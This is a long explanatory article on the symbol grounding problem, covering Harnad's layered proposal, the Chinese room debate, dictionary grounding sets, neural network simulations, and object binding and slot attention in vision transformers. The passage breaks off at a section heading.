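# The symbol grounding problem and the layered architectures proposed to solve it in artificial general intelligence

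## What the symbol grounding problem is

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how the symbols a machine manipulates can be about things in the world without a person interpreting them. For example, a household robot might store the line above(cup, table), which makes a person who reads it think of a cup and a table. The robot's program would run exactly as before if someone replaced "cup" with "G17" throughout its memory, so the word itself cannot connect the line to the cup. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the problem in the late 1980s, and researchers in artificial intelligence, cognitive science and the philosophy of mind have argued over it since.

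The problem bears on plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this definition, arguing that human cognition is not general either. However AGI is defined, a system with such broad abilities would have to reason and use language, for which symbols seem the natural tool, and also handle raw sensory data from the world.

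### Symbol systems

In the technical sense, a symbol is a token whose shape is arbitrary with respect to what it stands for, and which rules can combine with other tokens. Harnad lists eight criteria for a symbol system in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). The system contains physical tokens, such as marks on paper or states of a computer memory, some of which are basic and others strings of basic ones. Explicit rules, which are themselves made of tokens, combine and recombine the tokens based only on their shapes. A person can interpret the system as a whole, so that every part of it consistently stands for something.

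Suppose the robot's memory holds above(lamp, cup) and above(cup, table), together with a rule that adds above(x, z) whenever above(x, y) and above(y, z) are both present. The program adds above(lamp, table) by matching the token "cup" in the first entry with the identical token in the second. The conclusion is true of the room, although the program did not observe the room at any step of the inference.

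A thermostat fails the criteria. People can describe it as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but it does not contain that rule as tokens that other rules could take apart and reuse. Harnad keeps the criteria strict because a looser sense of "symbolic" would lose its link to the formal theory of computation. He notes Paul Kube's concern that requiring explicit rules made of tokens may exclude even some Turing machines, the abstract computers on which that theory rests.

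Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, made the most ambitious claim for such systems in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). Their physical symbol system hypothesis holds that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that any generally intelligent system will prove, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence, on the scale of human action. Newell and Simon offered this as an empirical law, like the doctrine that living things consist of cells, and accepted that it could be false.

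Newell and Simon (1976) held that an expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. For example, a robot's token designates a cup if having the token lets the robot fetch the cup, or act differently once the cup has moved. This definition specifies what the link between token and object must achieve, but not how a machine could acquire it.

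### The Chinese room and the robot reply

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) attacked the idea that the right program is enough for a mind. His example was the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a reader says no, although the story never mentions it, and Schank's programs could give answers of this kind. Supporters held that the programs literally understood the stories.

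Searle imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English. He knows no Chinese. The rules tell him which characters to pass out in response to those that come in, and they identify every character by its shape alone. Unknown to him, the people outside call the incoming batches a script, a story and questions, and call what he passes out answers. Once the rules are good enough, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, and a computer that follows the same rules has nothing that he lacks. He concludes that formal symbol manipulations have "only a syntax but no semantics", meaning that they follow rules about the symbols' shapes but the symbols have no meaning.

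Many critics answer that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and paper. Searle replies that if he memorised the rules and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him and he still would not understand Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland regard this kind of inference from part to whole as a fallacy, since a brain understands English although no single neuron does. In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, Müller (2015) also finds the inference invalid, but concludes that somebody still has to explain how a system can understand Chinese when its central symbol manipulator does not.

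One proposed explanation, the robot reply, is that a computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs would understand because it could perceive and act. Searle answers that this already concedes his main point, that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding, because it adds a causal relation with the outside world. He also thinks a body would not produce understanding. Some of the characters that reach him in the room might come from the robot's camera, and some of those he passes out might move its legs, but he would not know this and would still be matching shapes.

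Searle is right that anyone who relies on the camera and the motors has given up the claim that the program alone suffices, but the rest of his answer is weaker. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected in 1980 that a man sitting in the robot's head is the wrong causal connection, and that its failure does not show that every connection would fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which the robot and Searle are each asked what they see. The robot, asked in Chinese, might answer "My old friend Shakey", while Searle, asked in English, might mention the same four walls. This difference suggests that the man's ignorance settles little about the robot.

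### The Chinese/Chinese dictionary

Harnad borrowed Searle's example. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that Searle aimed it at neural networks as well as symbolic programs, while Harnad's problem concerns only symbolic programs, and that Harnad thinks the problem can be solved.

Harnad's own example is a person who has to learn Chinese as a second language using only a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The entry for "zebra" consists of the characters for "horse" and "stripes", and looking those up leads only to more characters, never to what anything means. Harnad calls this version difficult. It may not be hopeless, because people have deciphered ancient languages and secret codes from little more than text. He argues that they managed it because they already had a first language and experience of the world.

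Harnad then considers someone who must learn Chinese as a first language from the same dictionary, with no other language or experience to connect to the characters. He thinks this is impossible, and that it more closely matches the position of a purely symbolic program. In his view, adding the entire body of Chinese literature would not help, because its characters would still lead only to other characters.

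The example illustrates the difference between two ways a symbol can have meaning. Its meaning is intrinsic if the symbol is about its object because of how the system itself works, without an outside interpreter. Its meaning is parasitic if it depends on the meanings in the heads of the people who read the symbol, as with words printed in a book. The robot's "cup" also has parasitic meaning as long as only its programmers and users connect that token with cups. Harnad asks how a symbol system could have intrinsic meanings, and he calls the link that would supply them grounding.

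### Connecting the system "in the right way"

Defenders of the symbolic approach, including Fodor, usually reply that symbols get their meaning when the system is connected to the world "in the right way". In this view, a self-contained module does the thinking by manipulating symbols, and engineers only need to attach devices such as cameras and motors for the symbols to refer to what those devices detect and move.

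Harnad does not deny that connecting symbols to the world in the right way would give them meaning. He objects that making this connection is most of the problem, calling it "virtually coextensive with the problem of cognition itself". He remarks that if every definition in the Chinese dictionary came with the right connection to the world, a reader would hardly need the dictionary.

The robot's camera delivers a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. The numbers change whenever the light changes, the cup turns or a hand covers half of it, and a bowl in the right position may produce numbers closer to one cup's than another cup would. Some part of the machine has to sort these grids into cups and everything else. That part connects the word "cup" to cups, yet the reply implies that it is a minor addition.

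Harnad also attributes a familiar failure of symbolic programs to this missing connection. A program that describes a scene and answers questions about it sensibly may then give an answer implying that a telephone vanishes when its user hangs up and leaves the room. Programmers can add a rule for the telephone, but he expects unforeseen cases to keep arising without practical end as long as the symbols lack grounding. He supports this diagnosis with no experiment comparing grounded and ungrounded programs, and the same failures could also be explained by the programs having too few rules.

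### Symbolic and subsymbolic representation

Sorting camera images calls for a subsymbolic representation, which is a pattern of numbers, such as the activations in a neural network, whose parts do not individually work as symbols. Smolensky, in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), placed this kind of representation below the level of the concepts that people consciously use, because the numbers correspond to much finer features. A symbolic program stores "cup" as one label, which another label either matches or does not. A network might store a cup as several hundred numbers and a slightly different cup as slightly different numbers, so the numbers themselves reflect how similar the cups are.

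In 1990, symbol systems and neural networks seemed to have complementary strengths. Harnad considered symbol systems good at logic and language-like tasks, and neural networks good at recognition, motor skills and learning patterns from data. Symbolic programs needed an endless supply of special-purpose rules, while networks lacked what Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called systematicity, the property that anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs".

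McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, use small vectors to show the difficulty. If [2.0, −0.3] stands for "dogs" and [0.6, 1.8] for "jump", the simplest code for "dogs jump" is their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. Addition ignores order, so "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" get identical codes. One remedy, which Smolensky proposed in 1990, is to give each role in the sentence, such as subject or object, a vector too. The tensor product multiplies every number in a word's vector *f* by every number in its role's vector *r*, and the sentence's code is the sum of these products, Σ *f* ⊗ *r*. "Dogs" then contributes different numbers as subject than as object.

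McCoy and colleagues then asked whether ordinary networks develop this scheme without being designed to. They trained a second model, built on the formula plus a final linear transformation, to reproduce a network's internal vectors, then replaced the originals with its output. The network's behaviour changed little if at all, and they found this structure in all seven large language models they examined. When they edited the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject's position to the object's, the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

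The old division of labour has therefore weakened. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, judge that the gap between networks and people in combining known parts is smaller than ever, though capital letters or misspellings in a request can still change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues that networks still lack human-like systematicity. This dispute has limited bearing on grounding, because it concerns how internal states combine. A network could bind "cats" to the role of subject flawlessly, and it would still be an open question whether anything in it is about cats.

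### From pixels to symbols in layers

If networks can sort sensory data and symbols can support explicit reasoning, an obvious plan is to put symbols on top of networks. A layered architecture starts from raw data such as pixels, turns them into features and objects, groups the objects under concepts, and gives the concepts names that rules can combine. In the robot, light from the cup produces a grid of numbers. A network finds a region with a rim and a handle in that grid, and places its representation near those of other cups it has processed. The robot stores above(cup, table) in memory only after this placement triggers the token "cup". The token is now causally connected to the cup through the machine's processing, instead of depending on a programmer's choice of word. Harnad's solution, with sensory copies at the bottom and names at the top, is an early design of this type.

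### Two questions about grounding

Whether such a chain solves the problem depends on whether the question is an engineering one or a philosophical one. The engineering question is whether the symbol picks out the right things, which anyone can test by putting cups, mugs, bowls and photographs of cups in front of the camera and counting the errors. The philosophical question is whether the symbol means anything to the machine. A sorting machine in a crockery factory might print "cup" for every cup and for nothing else, but few people would say the word meant something to it.

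Müller makes a similar distinction, modelled on the philosopher David Chalmers's easy and hard problems of consciousness. The easy problem of grounding is to explain and reproduce the behavioural ability and the function of meaning in artificial agents. The hard problem is to explain how physics gives rise to meaning. Müller thinks the experience of understanding is part of understanding, so the hard problem of grounding includes the difficulty of explaining consciousness, and may be badly formed if the hard problem of consciousness is. He considers only the easy problem urgent.

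Researchers disagree about how much either question matters for AGI. Harnad wrote that grounding is strictly a problem for models of the mind, and that an automated dictionary can do its job without intrinsic meanings, though he suspected that grounding would improve performance in robotics and machine vision. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) counts grounding among twenty-three structural constraints on any general intelligence, partly because an agent whose symbols have no tie to the shared world could not serve as a witness or make a contract. This legal argument bears on the engineering question, since it calls for symbols that reliably pick out the right things, but it does not obviously require that the symbols mean anything to the agent.

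Solving the engineering question may also leave the philosophical one unanswered. Harnad argued in 2012 that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack the feeling of understanding. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi require that a solution presuppose no meanings, whether built in or supplied from outside. Müller doubts that any system can meet that condition.

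## Harnad's three layers: icons, categories and names

Harnad's own solution starts from people's abilities to tell things apart, handle them, identify them, describe them, and produce and respond to descriptions. He built mainly on two of these, discrimination and identification. Discrimination means judging whether two inputs are the same and, if not, how different they are. Identification means giving an input a name that it shares with every other member of its class. People can discriminate things that they cannot identify. For example, a child who has never heard the word "cup" can see that two cups look more alike than a cup and a plate. Harnad concluded that the two abilities need different internal representations, and he placed symbols in a layer above both representations.

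### Icons

An iconic representation is an internal analogue copy of the pattern that an object makes on the senses, such as the shape a horse casts on the retina. To compare two horses, the system overlays their icons and measures how much they differ. This process does not require an inner observer to look at the icons.

Icons cannot identify anything, because nothing in them marks where one category ends and the next begins. Suppose the household robot stores an icon of every view of a cup that its camera has taken. A new view will match none of them exactly, so the robot needs a threshold for how much mismatch to allow. But a bowl can resemble a stored cup more closely than another cup does, so no threshold admits every cup and excludes every bowl. Harnad accepts that icons might suffice if obvious gaps separated all the categories that anyone wanted to name, but icons of cups shade into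 icons of bowls, jugs and vases.

The robot could instead copy the name of the closest stored icon, and programs that work this way classify images with some success. But they depend on names that someone attached to the icons and on a measure of closeness that gives weight to the right differences, neither of which the icons contain.

### Categories and neural networks

A categorical representation is an icon reduced to the features that distinguish members of a category from non-members with which they could be confused. For a cup, these might include the handle and the ratio of height to width, but not colour, lighting or viewing angle. Harnad allows that some detectors for such features may have evolved. People must still learn most categories, because evolution could not have equipped them for every one they now need.

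Harnad proposes neural networks as a natural mechanism for this learning, though perhaps not the only one. The network receives an icon, produces a name, and then receives the correct name as feedback. It adjusts its connection weights to favour the features, and combinations of features, that reliably go with that name, until it no longer confuses the categories it has been shown. The network then serves as the connection between the name and the object. Someone has to supply the correct names, which Taddeo and Floridi's ban on meanings from outside seems to rule out.

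In Harnad's view, neither kind of representation means anything yet. Like the image in a camera, an icon does not mean its object, and a categorical representation only picks out a class. Even a name that the system reliably produces when shown a horse belongs to what he calls "an inert taxonomy". The name becomes a symbol when the system can combine it with other names into statements that could be true or false. By this standard, the crockery machine that prints "cup" for every cup has no symbols.

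### How "zebra" inherits its grounding

Harnad's example of such a combination is

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes".

Suppose that someone has learned from experience to identify horses and stripes, and knows that "zebra" means a horse with stripes, but has never seen a zebra. When a zebra appears, its icon activates both the horse detector and the stripe detector. These supply the names "horse" and "stripes", and the definition links them to "zebra", so the person can name the animal at first sight without having a zebra detector. "Zebra" is about zebras because its definition consists of words that already have detectors, and Harnad describes the word as inheriting their grounding.

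Harnad concludes from the example that once a system has a grounded set of elementary names, it can generate the rest of a natural language's symbol strings just by combining those names. Combining names can also define things that do not exist. In *The Grounding and Sharing of Symbols*, Cangelosi gives the example of a unicorn, whose definition a system can build from the grounded words "horse" and "horn".

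### Why there is no independent symbolic module

Many researchers expected symbolic methods, working down from reasoning, to meet sensory methods working up from perception. Harnad calls this expectation "hopelessly modular" and holds that the only workable route is to build up from the senses. In his proposed system, how a token is handled depends on both its shape and the icons and categorical representations beneath it, so the symbolic level cannot run on its own. He argues that building an independent symbolic level would only disconnect the symbols from their meanings.

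Harnad is less clear about how the sensory layers would constrain reasoning. In the zebra example, they matter when the system checks an image against the definition, but a program could still derive "zebras are animals" from "horses are animals" by matching tokens. He knew of no formal analysis of such systems.

Harnad proposes two tests of whether a system's symbols have meanings of their own. The system must meet the eight criteria for a symbol system, and it must be able to discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. He accepts that a system could pass both without having subjective meaning, but thinks no test can come closer to detecting it.

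### Testing the scheme in small networks

If categorical representations work as Harnad suggests, learning a category should make its members seem more alike and members of different categories seem less alike, an effect psychologists call categorical perception. Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad (2002), in *Symbol Grounding and the Symbolic Theft Hypothesis*, describe an early simulation of this effect by Harnad, Hanson and Lubin. Small networks first learned to reproduce lines of different lengths, which gave a baseline for how far apart the lines lay in the networks' internal activations. They then learned to sort the lines into short, middle and long. Learning to sort pushed lines near a category boundary away from it and moved lines of the same category closer together. Later work found no such effect when the task was very easy, because the categories were already separate, or when it was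 too hard to learn.

A larger simulation tested whether grounding can pass from one word to another. Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad (2000), in *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft*, used images of circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles, 64 of each, in eight sizes and eight positions. Each network had 49 input units that served as a retina, each summarising a small round patch of the image, and six that stood for the words "circle", "ellipse", "square", "rectangle", "symmetric" and "asymmetric". The inputs fed into only five hidden units, which fed into an output layer with the same arrangement of 49 and six units.

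Ten networks, which differed in their random starting weights, went through three stages of training:

1. The network received an image and had to output the largest example of that shape. This stage took 10,000 passes through the images.
2. The network had to output the shape's name as well. It took 2,000 passes, during which the network also practised reproducing names.
3. The network received no images. It received pairs of words, such as "circle" with "symmetric" or "ellipse" with "asymmetric", and had to output both words. This took 1,000 passes.

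The researchers then presented images alone. No network had received an image together with the word "symmetric", so a network could give the right answer only if the word had become connected to images through "circle" and "square". The networks named the basic shape correctly in 97% of trials and gave the correct new word in 92%. Control networks that skipped the naming stage scored 15% and 63%.

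The 63% is less impressive than it looks, because guessing between "symmetric" and "asymmetric" would give about half. Five of the ten control networks were right about every circle and square and wrong about every ellipse and rectangle, as a network that always answered "symmetric" would be. Eight of the ten fully trained networks met the researchers' standard of at least 50% correct on every shape, compared with three of the ten controls. Cangelosi and colleagues also report an extremely high statistical significance based on 2,560 naming trials, but those trials came from only ten networks in each group, so the number of networks that met the standard is a safer guide.

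The three controls probably succeeded because the networks had partly formed the new category before they were trained on its name. A network's five hidden activations can be treated as a point in five-dimensional space, where distance measures how differently the network represents two images. After the first stage, circles lay 0.82 from squares and ellipses 0.91 from rectangles, while every pair that mixed a symmetric with an asymmetric shape lay at least 1.12 apart. The researchers call this a "prepared" category and say that equal starting distances would make a harder test.

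The same space also showed categorical perception. The spread of images around the centre of their category fell from 0.315 before training to 0.2 after sorting and 0.172 after naming. The average distance between category centres rose from 0.15 to 1.14 and then to 1.16. Sorting therefore produced almost all the separation between the shapes, and naming mainly tightened each group.

The researchers also simulated Harnad's zebra example. Networks learned to name pictures of horses, turtles, stripes and spots, and then learned from words alone that "horse" with "stripes" goes with "zebra" and that "turtle" with "spots" goes with "sportoise". When first shown the new animals, they named 83% correctly. Eight of the ten networks succeeded with both animals, while no control network did. Cangelosi and colleagues give the controls' overall score as 7%, but the scores they list for each network average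 about 36%, mostly from correct answers on the zebra. Four controls named every zebra and no sportoise, so they had probably learned to answer "zebra" to anything. The trained networks still did better than the controls, but the gap is smaller than the published overall scores imply.

### Toil and theft

Cangelosi and Harnad call learning from direct experience with feedback "sensorimotor toil". They call learning a category from a description "symbolic theft", because the learner benefits from someone else's toil, though the other person usually loses nothing. In *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft Over Sensorimotor Toil* (2000), they suggested that the advantage of theft over toil explains why language evolved, and tested the idea on a simulated population of 100 foragers controlled by neural networks.

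The foragers had to eat mushrooms with black spots, mark the location of those with a dark stalk, and eat, mark and later return to those with both. All of them learned by toil to eat and mark, and to make the corresponding calls. Some, the toilers, then learned to return by toil, from the mushrooms' features, while others, the thieves, learned it only from hearing the calls. The thieves returned correctly to 55 mushrooms and the toilers to 44. When equal numbers of each competed to reproduce, thieves made up the whole population in fewer than ten generations.

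The result depended on plentiful food. Cangelosi and colleagues report that when mushrooms were scarce and a caller could lose its meal, learning by toil did better and the foragers stopped calling. Calling only to relatives was then more successful than calling to everyone. The simulation therefore supports the claim that learning from others' words is an advantage when sharing them does the speaker little harm, more than it supports an account of how language began.

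### How many words need direct grounding?

If theft is so efficient, a system may need to learn very few words by toil. In *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?*, Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues (2008) define a grounding set as a set of words that would let someone who knows them learn every other word in the dictionary from definitions alone. The mathematical problem is to find the smallest such set.

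The method is easiest to follow in a dictionary of five words:

| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| zebra | a horse with stripes |
| horse | an animal |
| animal | a horse or the like |
| stripe | a line |
| line | a stripe |

A dictionary can be represented as a graph in which each word is a point and an arrow runs from each defining word to the word it defines. "Zebra" appears in no definition, so it isn't needed to learn any other word and can be removed. In a real dictionary, removing such words leaves others that no remaining definition uses, and these are removed in turn until every word left is used in a remaining definition. The words left are the dictionary's kernel, which in the zebra example consists of "horse", "animal", "stripe" and "line".

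The kernel contains two loops, one between "horse" and "animal" and one between "stripe" and "line". A reader who knows no word in a loop can never learn any word in it, because learning each one requires already knowing the word before it. If the reader knows at least one word in every loop, the unknown words form no loop among themselves. There is then always an unknown word whose definition uses only known words, so the reader can learn the remaining words one at a time. A grounding set is therefore exactly a set that contains at least one word from every loop, which graph theorists call a feedback vertex set.

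To find the smallest one, let *x* be 1 for each word in the set and 0 for each word outside it. The problem is to minimise

*x*(horse) + *x*(animal) + *x*(stripe) + *x*(line)

subject to *x*(horse) + *x*(animal) ≥ 1 and *x*(stripe) + *x*(line) ≥ 1.

A reader must start with at least two words to learn the rest, and four different pairs are enough. A reader who starts with "horse" and "line" learns "animal" and "stripe" from them, and then "zebra".

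Real dictionaries contain an enormous number of loops, and the general problem is NP-hard, which means that probably no algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, gave the problem in this form to optimisation software and added the constraints for loops only as they were needed. They analysed four English dictionaries:

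| Dictionary | Words | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

In each case, about 1.5% of the words or slightly fewer are enough to define the rest. The figures for the two large dictionaries are close approximations, so the true minimum may be a little lower. Each of these dictionaries has a vast number of equally small grounding sets, while the toy dictionary has four.

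These numbers depend on simplifications. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues used only the first meaning of each word and treated definitions as unordered lists of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025), in *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions*, tried to handle multiple meanings better by converting the definitions in eight dictionaries into graphs of concepts, in which different senses of a word can have different labels. They still had to keep only the first definition when several had the same label, and they lost more definitions than the older method did. They simplified the resulting graphs but did not compute the smallest grounding sets.

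In the toy dictionary, "animal" and "line" form a grounding set just as good as "horse" and "stripe". Yet a robot that could recognise animals and knew only that a horse is "an animal" would call every cow a horse. Blondin Massé and colleagues acknowledge that definitions rarely give complete conditions for applying a word, but assume that they come close enough for most readers. The 373 words break every circle in the Cambridge dictionary, but a machine that had to recognise what all the other words refer to would probably need more. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues expect people to learn from a mix of experience and description throughout life, rather than learning one such set from experience and everything else from definitions. The exception is the start, when some words must come from experience alone.

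### Abstract words and confusable alternatives

Feature detectors suit words for things people can see or touch, which suggests that directly grounded words should be concrete, but the dictionaries only partly support this. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues divide the kernel into a large core, whose words all define one another directly or through other words, and small groups of satellite words around it. Core words tend to be common and learned early, but only the satellites are more concrete than the rest of the dictionary. Yet the core supplies between 51% and 84% of the words in the smallest grounding sets. Goulet and colleagues likewise found that as they reduced their concept graphs, the remaining words were more abstract and learned at a younger age.

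Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues reply that people can learn some abstract words from examples. Someone can point to gleeful and gloomy people to teach "glee", and perhaps to good and bad acts to teach "goodness". Other words need a definition, such as their invented "peekaboo-unicorn", a one-horned horse that vanishes whenever anyone looks at it. This account is reasonable for words like these, but it is less clear which sensory features a detector for "truth" would extract, and neither the networks nor the dictionary studies tested such a detector.

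Function words such as "not" and "or" pose a separate difficulty. In a 15-word example dictionary from Blondin Massé and colleagues, each of these two words is defined only by itself, so every grounding set must include both. The study of full dictionaries leaves such words out. Harnad's definition of "zebra" as "horse" & "stripes" also depends on one, since the "&" gets its effect from the rule that processes it and not from an icon or category. The "&" is too weak for the task, because a system that only checked for a horse and stripes would call a brown horse in front of a striped awning a zebra. To require that the stripes be on the horse, the system needs to represent a relation, as the robot does when it stores above(cup, table), and Harnad's example does not show how it would acquire one.

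In the categorical layer, the features that identify a category depend on which other categories the learner must distinguish it from. A network trained only on cups and plates can identify cups by their height, but it will then mistake a vase for a cup. Harnad accepts that such learning is provisional, since it resolves only confusions among the examples seen so far. He does not say which alternatives a system should be trained on or how it could tell that it has seen enough of them.

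This gap also affects inherited words. A person who learned "horse" among cows and dogs will probably accept a zebra as a horse with stripes. Someone who grew up among zebras, and was corrected whenever they called one a horse, has learned to treat stripes as a sign that an animal is not a horse. For that person "horse & stripes" picks out nothing, although both words are grounded and the definition is the same. This difficulty did not arise in the simulated networks, because the researchers had chosen in advance the few shapes and animals the networks would have to tell apart.

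## From pixels to features, objects and discrete codes

The networks in Cangelosi's simulations received one shape at a time, so they did not have to group the parts of an image that belong together. A household robot's camera records the cup, the table, a spoon and the wall behind them as a single grid of numbers. The robot has to turn this grid into units before it can apply the word "cup" to one of them. Designers usually convert pixels into features and group the features into objects. Some also replace the features with entries from a finite list of codes.

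### Patches and embeddings

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, because every pixel has one value each for red, green and blue. A vision transformer, a widely used type of neural network for images, cuts the image into square patches. If each patch is 14 pixels wide, there are 16 × 16 = 256 patches, and each holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers.

The network multiplies the 588 numbers by a learned matrix to get an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the patch as a point in a learned space. In the small version of DINOv2, a vision transformer from Meta, the embedding has 384 numbers. The network also adds a vector for the patch's position, since the embedding would otherwise not show where in the image the patch was.

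So far the embedding reflects only the colours and edges inside one patch, and a patch from the middle of a white cup may be identical to one from a white wall. Each layer of the network then performs self-attention, which scores every patch against every other and adds to each embedding an average of the others, weighted towards those that scored highly. After a dozen or more layers, the embedding of the white patch depends on the rim and handle around it, so it can lie close to the embeddings of patches from other cups and far from those of the wall. Such an embedding discards much of the original pattern, which Harnad's icons preserve, and it does not belong to a single category as his categorical representations do.

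### Training without labels

Harnad's networks needed someone to supply the correct names, but self-supervised training uses only images at this stage. The DINO method, which DINOv2 extends, trains a student network to match the output of a teacher network, whose weights are a running average of the student's own. The two networks receive different views of the same photograph, made by cropping, blurring or recolouring it. The views share their objects but not their exact pixels, so the student can match the teacher only if its output depends on what the views have in common. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* that this is why the method produces features that belong to objects. DINOv2 also hides some patches from the student and trains it to match the teacher's output for them.

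People still influence the result by choosing how to alter the photographs. Recolouring, for example, pushes the network to treat a red cup and a blue cup alike, which suits the word "cup" better than the phrase "the red cup".

Siméoni (2025) describes a much larger successor in *DINOv3*. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), the main network has seven billion parameters and learned from 1.689 billion images taken from public Instagram posts. Training at this scale showed that the network's summary of the whole image can keep improving while the spatial organisation of its patch embeddings gets worse (*GramLoop*, 2026).

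DINOv3 counters this with a method called Gram anchoring. Let *X* be a table with one row per patch, in which each row is the patch's embedding scaled to length 1. The product *XXᵀ* then lists how similar every patch is to every other, and training penalises the squared difference

‖*XXᵀ*(student) − *XXᵀ*(earlier snapshot)‖².

Suppose an earlier snapshot of the network gave two cup patches a similarity of 0.9, and a cup patch and a table patch 0.2. The individual embeddings may change freely, but the penalty grows if the similarity between the cup and table patches rises to 0.7. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a variant using a DINO snapshot improved the matching of corresponding patches across views in a mid-sized network, but not consistently in a larger one.

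### The binding problem

A system that registers only the features "red", "blue", "cup" and "bowl" cannot distinguish a red cup and a blue bowl from a blue cup and a red bowl. Assigning features to the right objects is called the binding problem. It is the visual counterpart of the difficulty with "dogs chase cats", and it explains why Harnad's "horse" & "stripes" accepts a brown horse in front of a striped awning. Binding takes effort for people too. Li and colleagues cite the difficulty of searching a scene for a combination of features, and Balint's syndrome, in which patients still perceive features but fail to bind them.

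To find out whether vision transformers already solve part of the problem, Li and colleagues trained a small classifier, or probe, to judge from two patch embeddings *x* and *y* whether the patches belong to the same object. Its most successful form was

σ(*xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y* + *b*),

where the training sets the matrices *W₁* and *W₂* and the number *b*, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The formula multiplies features of one patch by features of the other, so it can detect a match. A probe that only added up evidence from each patch separately did worse.

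The probe was right for 90.2% of the pairs on the large DINOv2 network, 82.9% on CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions, and only 76.3% on MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. Always answering "different" would have been right for 72.6%. All three networks are vision transformers, so the ability seems to come more from the training objective than from the architecture. Removing the signal from the network's activations made the network perform worse, which suggests that it uses the signal.

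In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) found that the probe became steadily less likely to link two patches of one object as the distance between them grew, until the probability levelled off above zero. The signal was also weaker for large objects, and it separated two objects of the same class less reliably than objects of different classes. A robot might therefore fail to link the two ends of a long table, or treat two neighbouring cups as one.

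Even a perfect probe would judge only pairs of patches. A probe's judgements can also conflict, for example by linking patch A to B and B to C but not A to C. A rule about cups needs a single item to apply to, so the system has to choose one grouping of the patches.

### Slot attention

Slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, produces such a grouping. A slot is a vector that can come to represent any object in the image. The method starts from the embeddings *x₁*, …, *x_N* of the image's parts and a chosen number of slots *s₁*, …, *s_K*:

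1. The program draws the starting value of every slot at random from the same learned distribution.
2. It scores each part *i* against each slot *j*: *M_ij* = *k*(*x_i*) · *q*(*s_j*) / √*D*, where *k* and *q* are learned linear maps into a common space with *D* dimensions.
3. It turns each part's scores into shares that sum to 1 across the slots: *A_ij* = exp(*M_ij*) / Σ_*l* exp(*M_il*).
4. It divides every share by the slot's total, *W_ij* = *A_ij* / Σ_*l* *A_lj*, and uses the results as weights in an average: *u_j* = Σ_*i* *W_ij* *v*(*x_i*), where *v* is another learned map.
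5. A small recurrent network combines *u_j* with the slot's previous value to give its new value.

The program then returns to step 2 with the new slots. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds.

Suppose an image has two cup patches and one table patch, and there are two slots. Each cup patch scores 2 with slot A and 0 with slot B, and the table patch has the reverse scores. A cup patch's shares are *e*² / (*e*² + 1) ≈ 0.88 for slot A and 0.12 for slot B. Slot A's shares of the three patches are 0.88, 0.88 and 0.12, which add up to 1.88, so its new content is an average of the patches with weights of about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. In the next round, slot A resembles the cup patches more closely and takes a larger share of them.

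The normalisation in step 3 is the main difference from ordinary attention, which would make each slot's shares sum to 1 across the patches. Both slots could then draw on the cup while neither drew on the table. Step 3 instead gives each patch a fixed total to divide among the slots, so a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others. Researchers call this competition. The procedure is related to soft k-means, a standard method for sorting points into clusters.

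These steps don't define what an object is. In the original method for finding objects without labels, a second network rebuilds the image from the slots alone, turning each slot into a partial picture and a mask that shows where it goes. With only a few slots, it is efficient for each to cover a region whose parts can be predicted from one another, and in simple scenes such regions are objects. On computer-generated scenes of plain geometric solids, slot attention scored 98.8 out of 100 for agreement with the true grouping, against 60.4 for a network without competition between slots. Because all slots start from the same distribution, the program can use more of them after training than during it.

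### Finding objects in photographs

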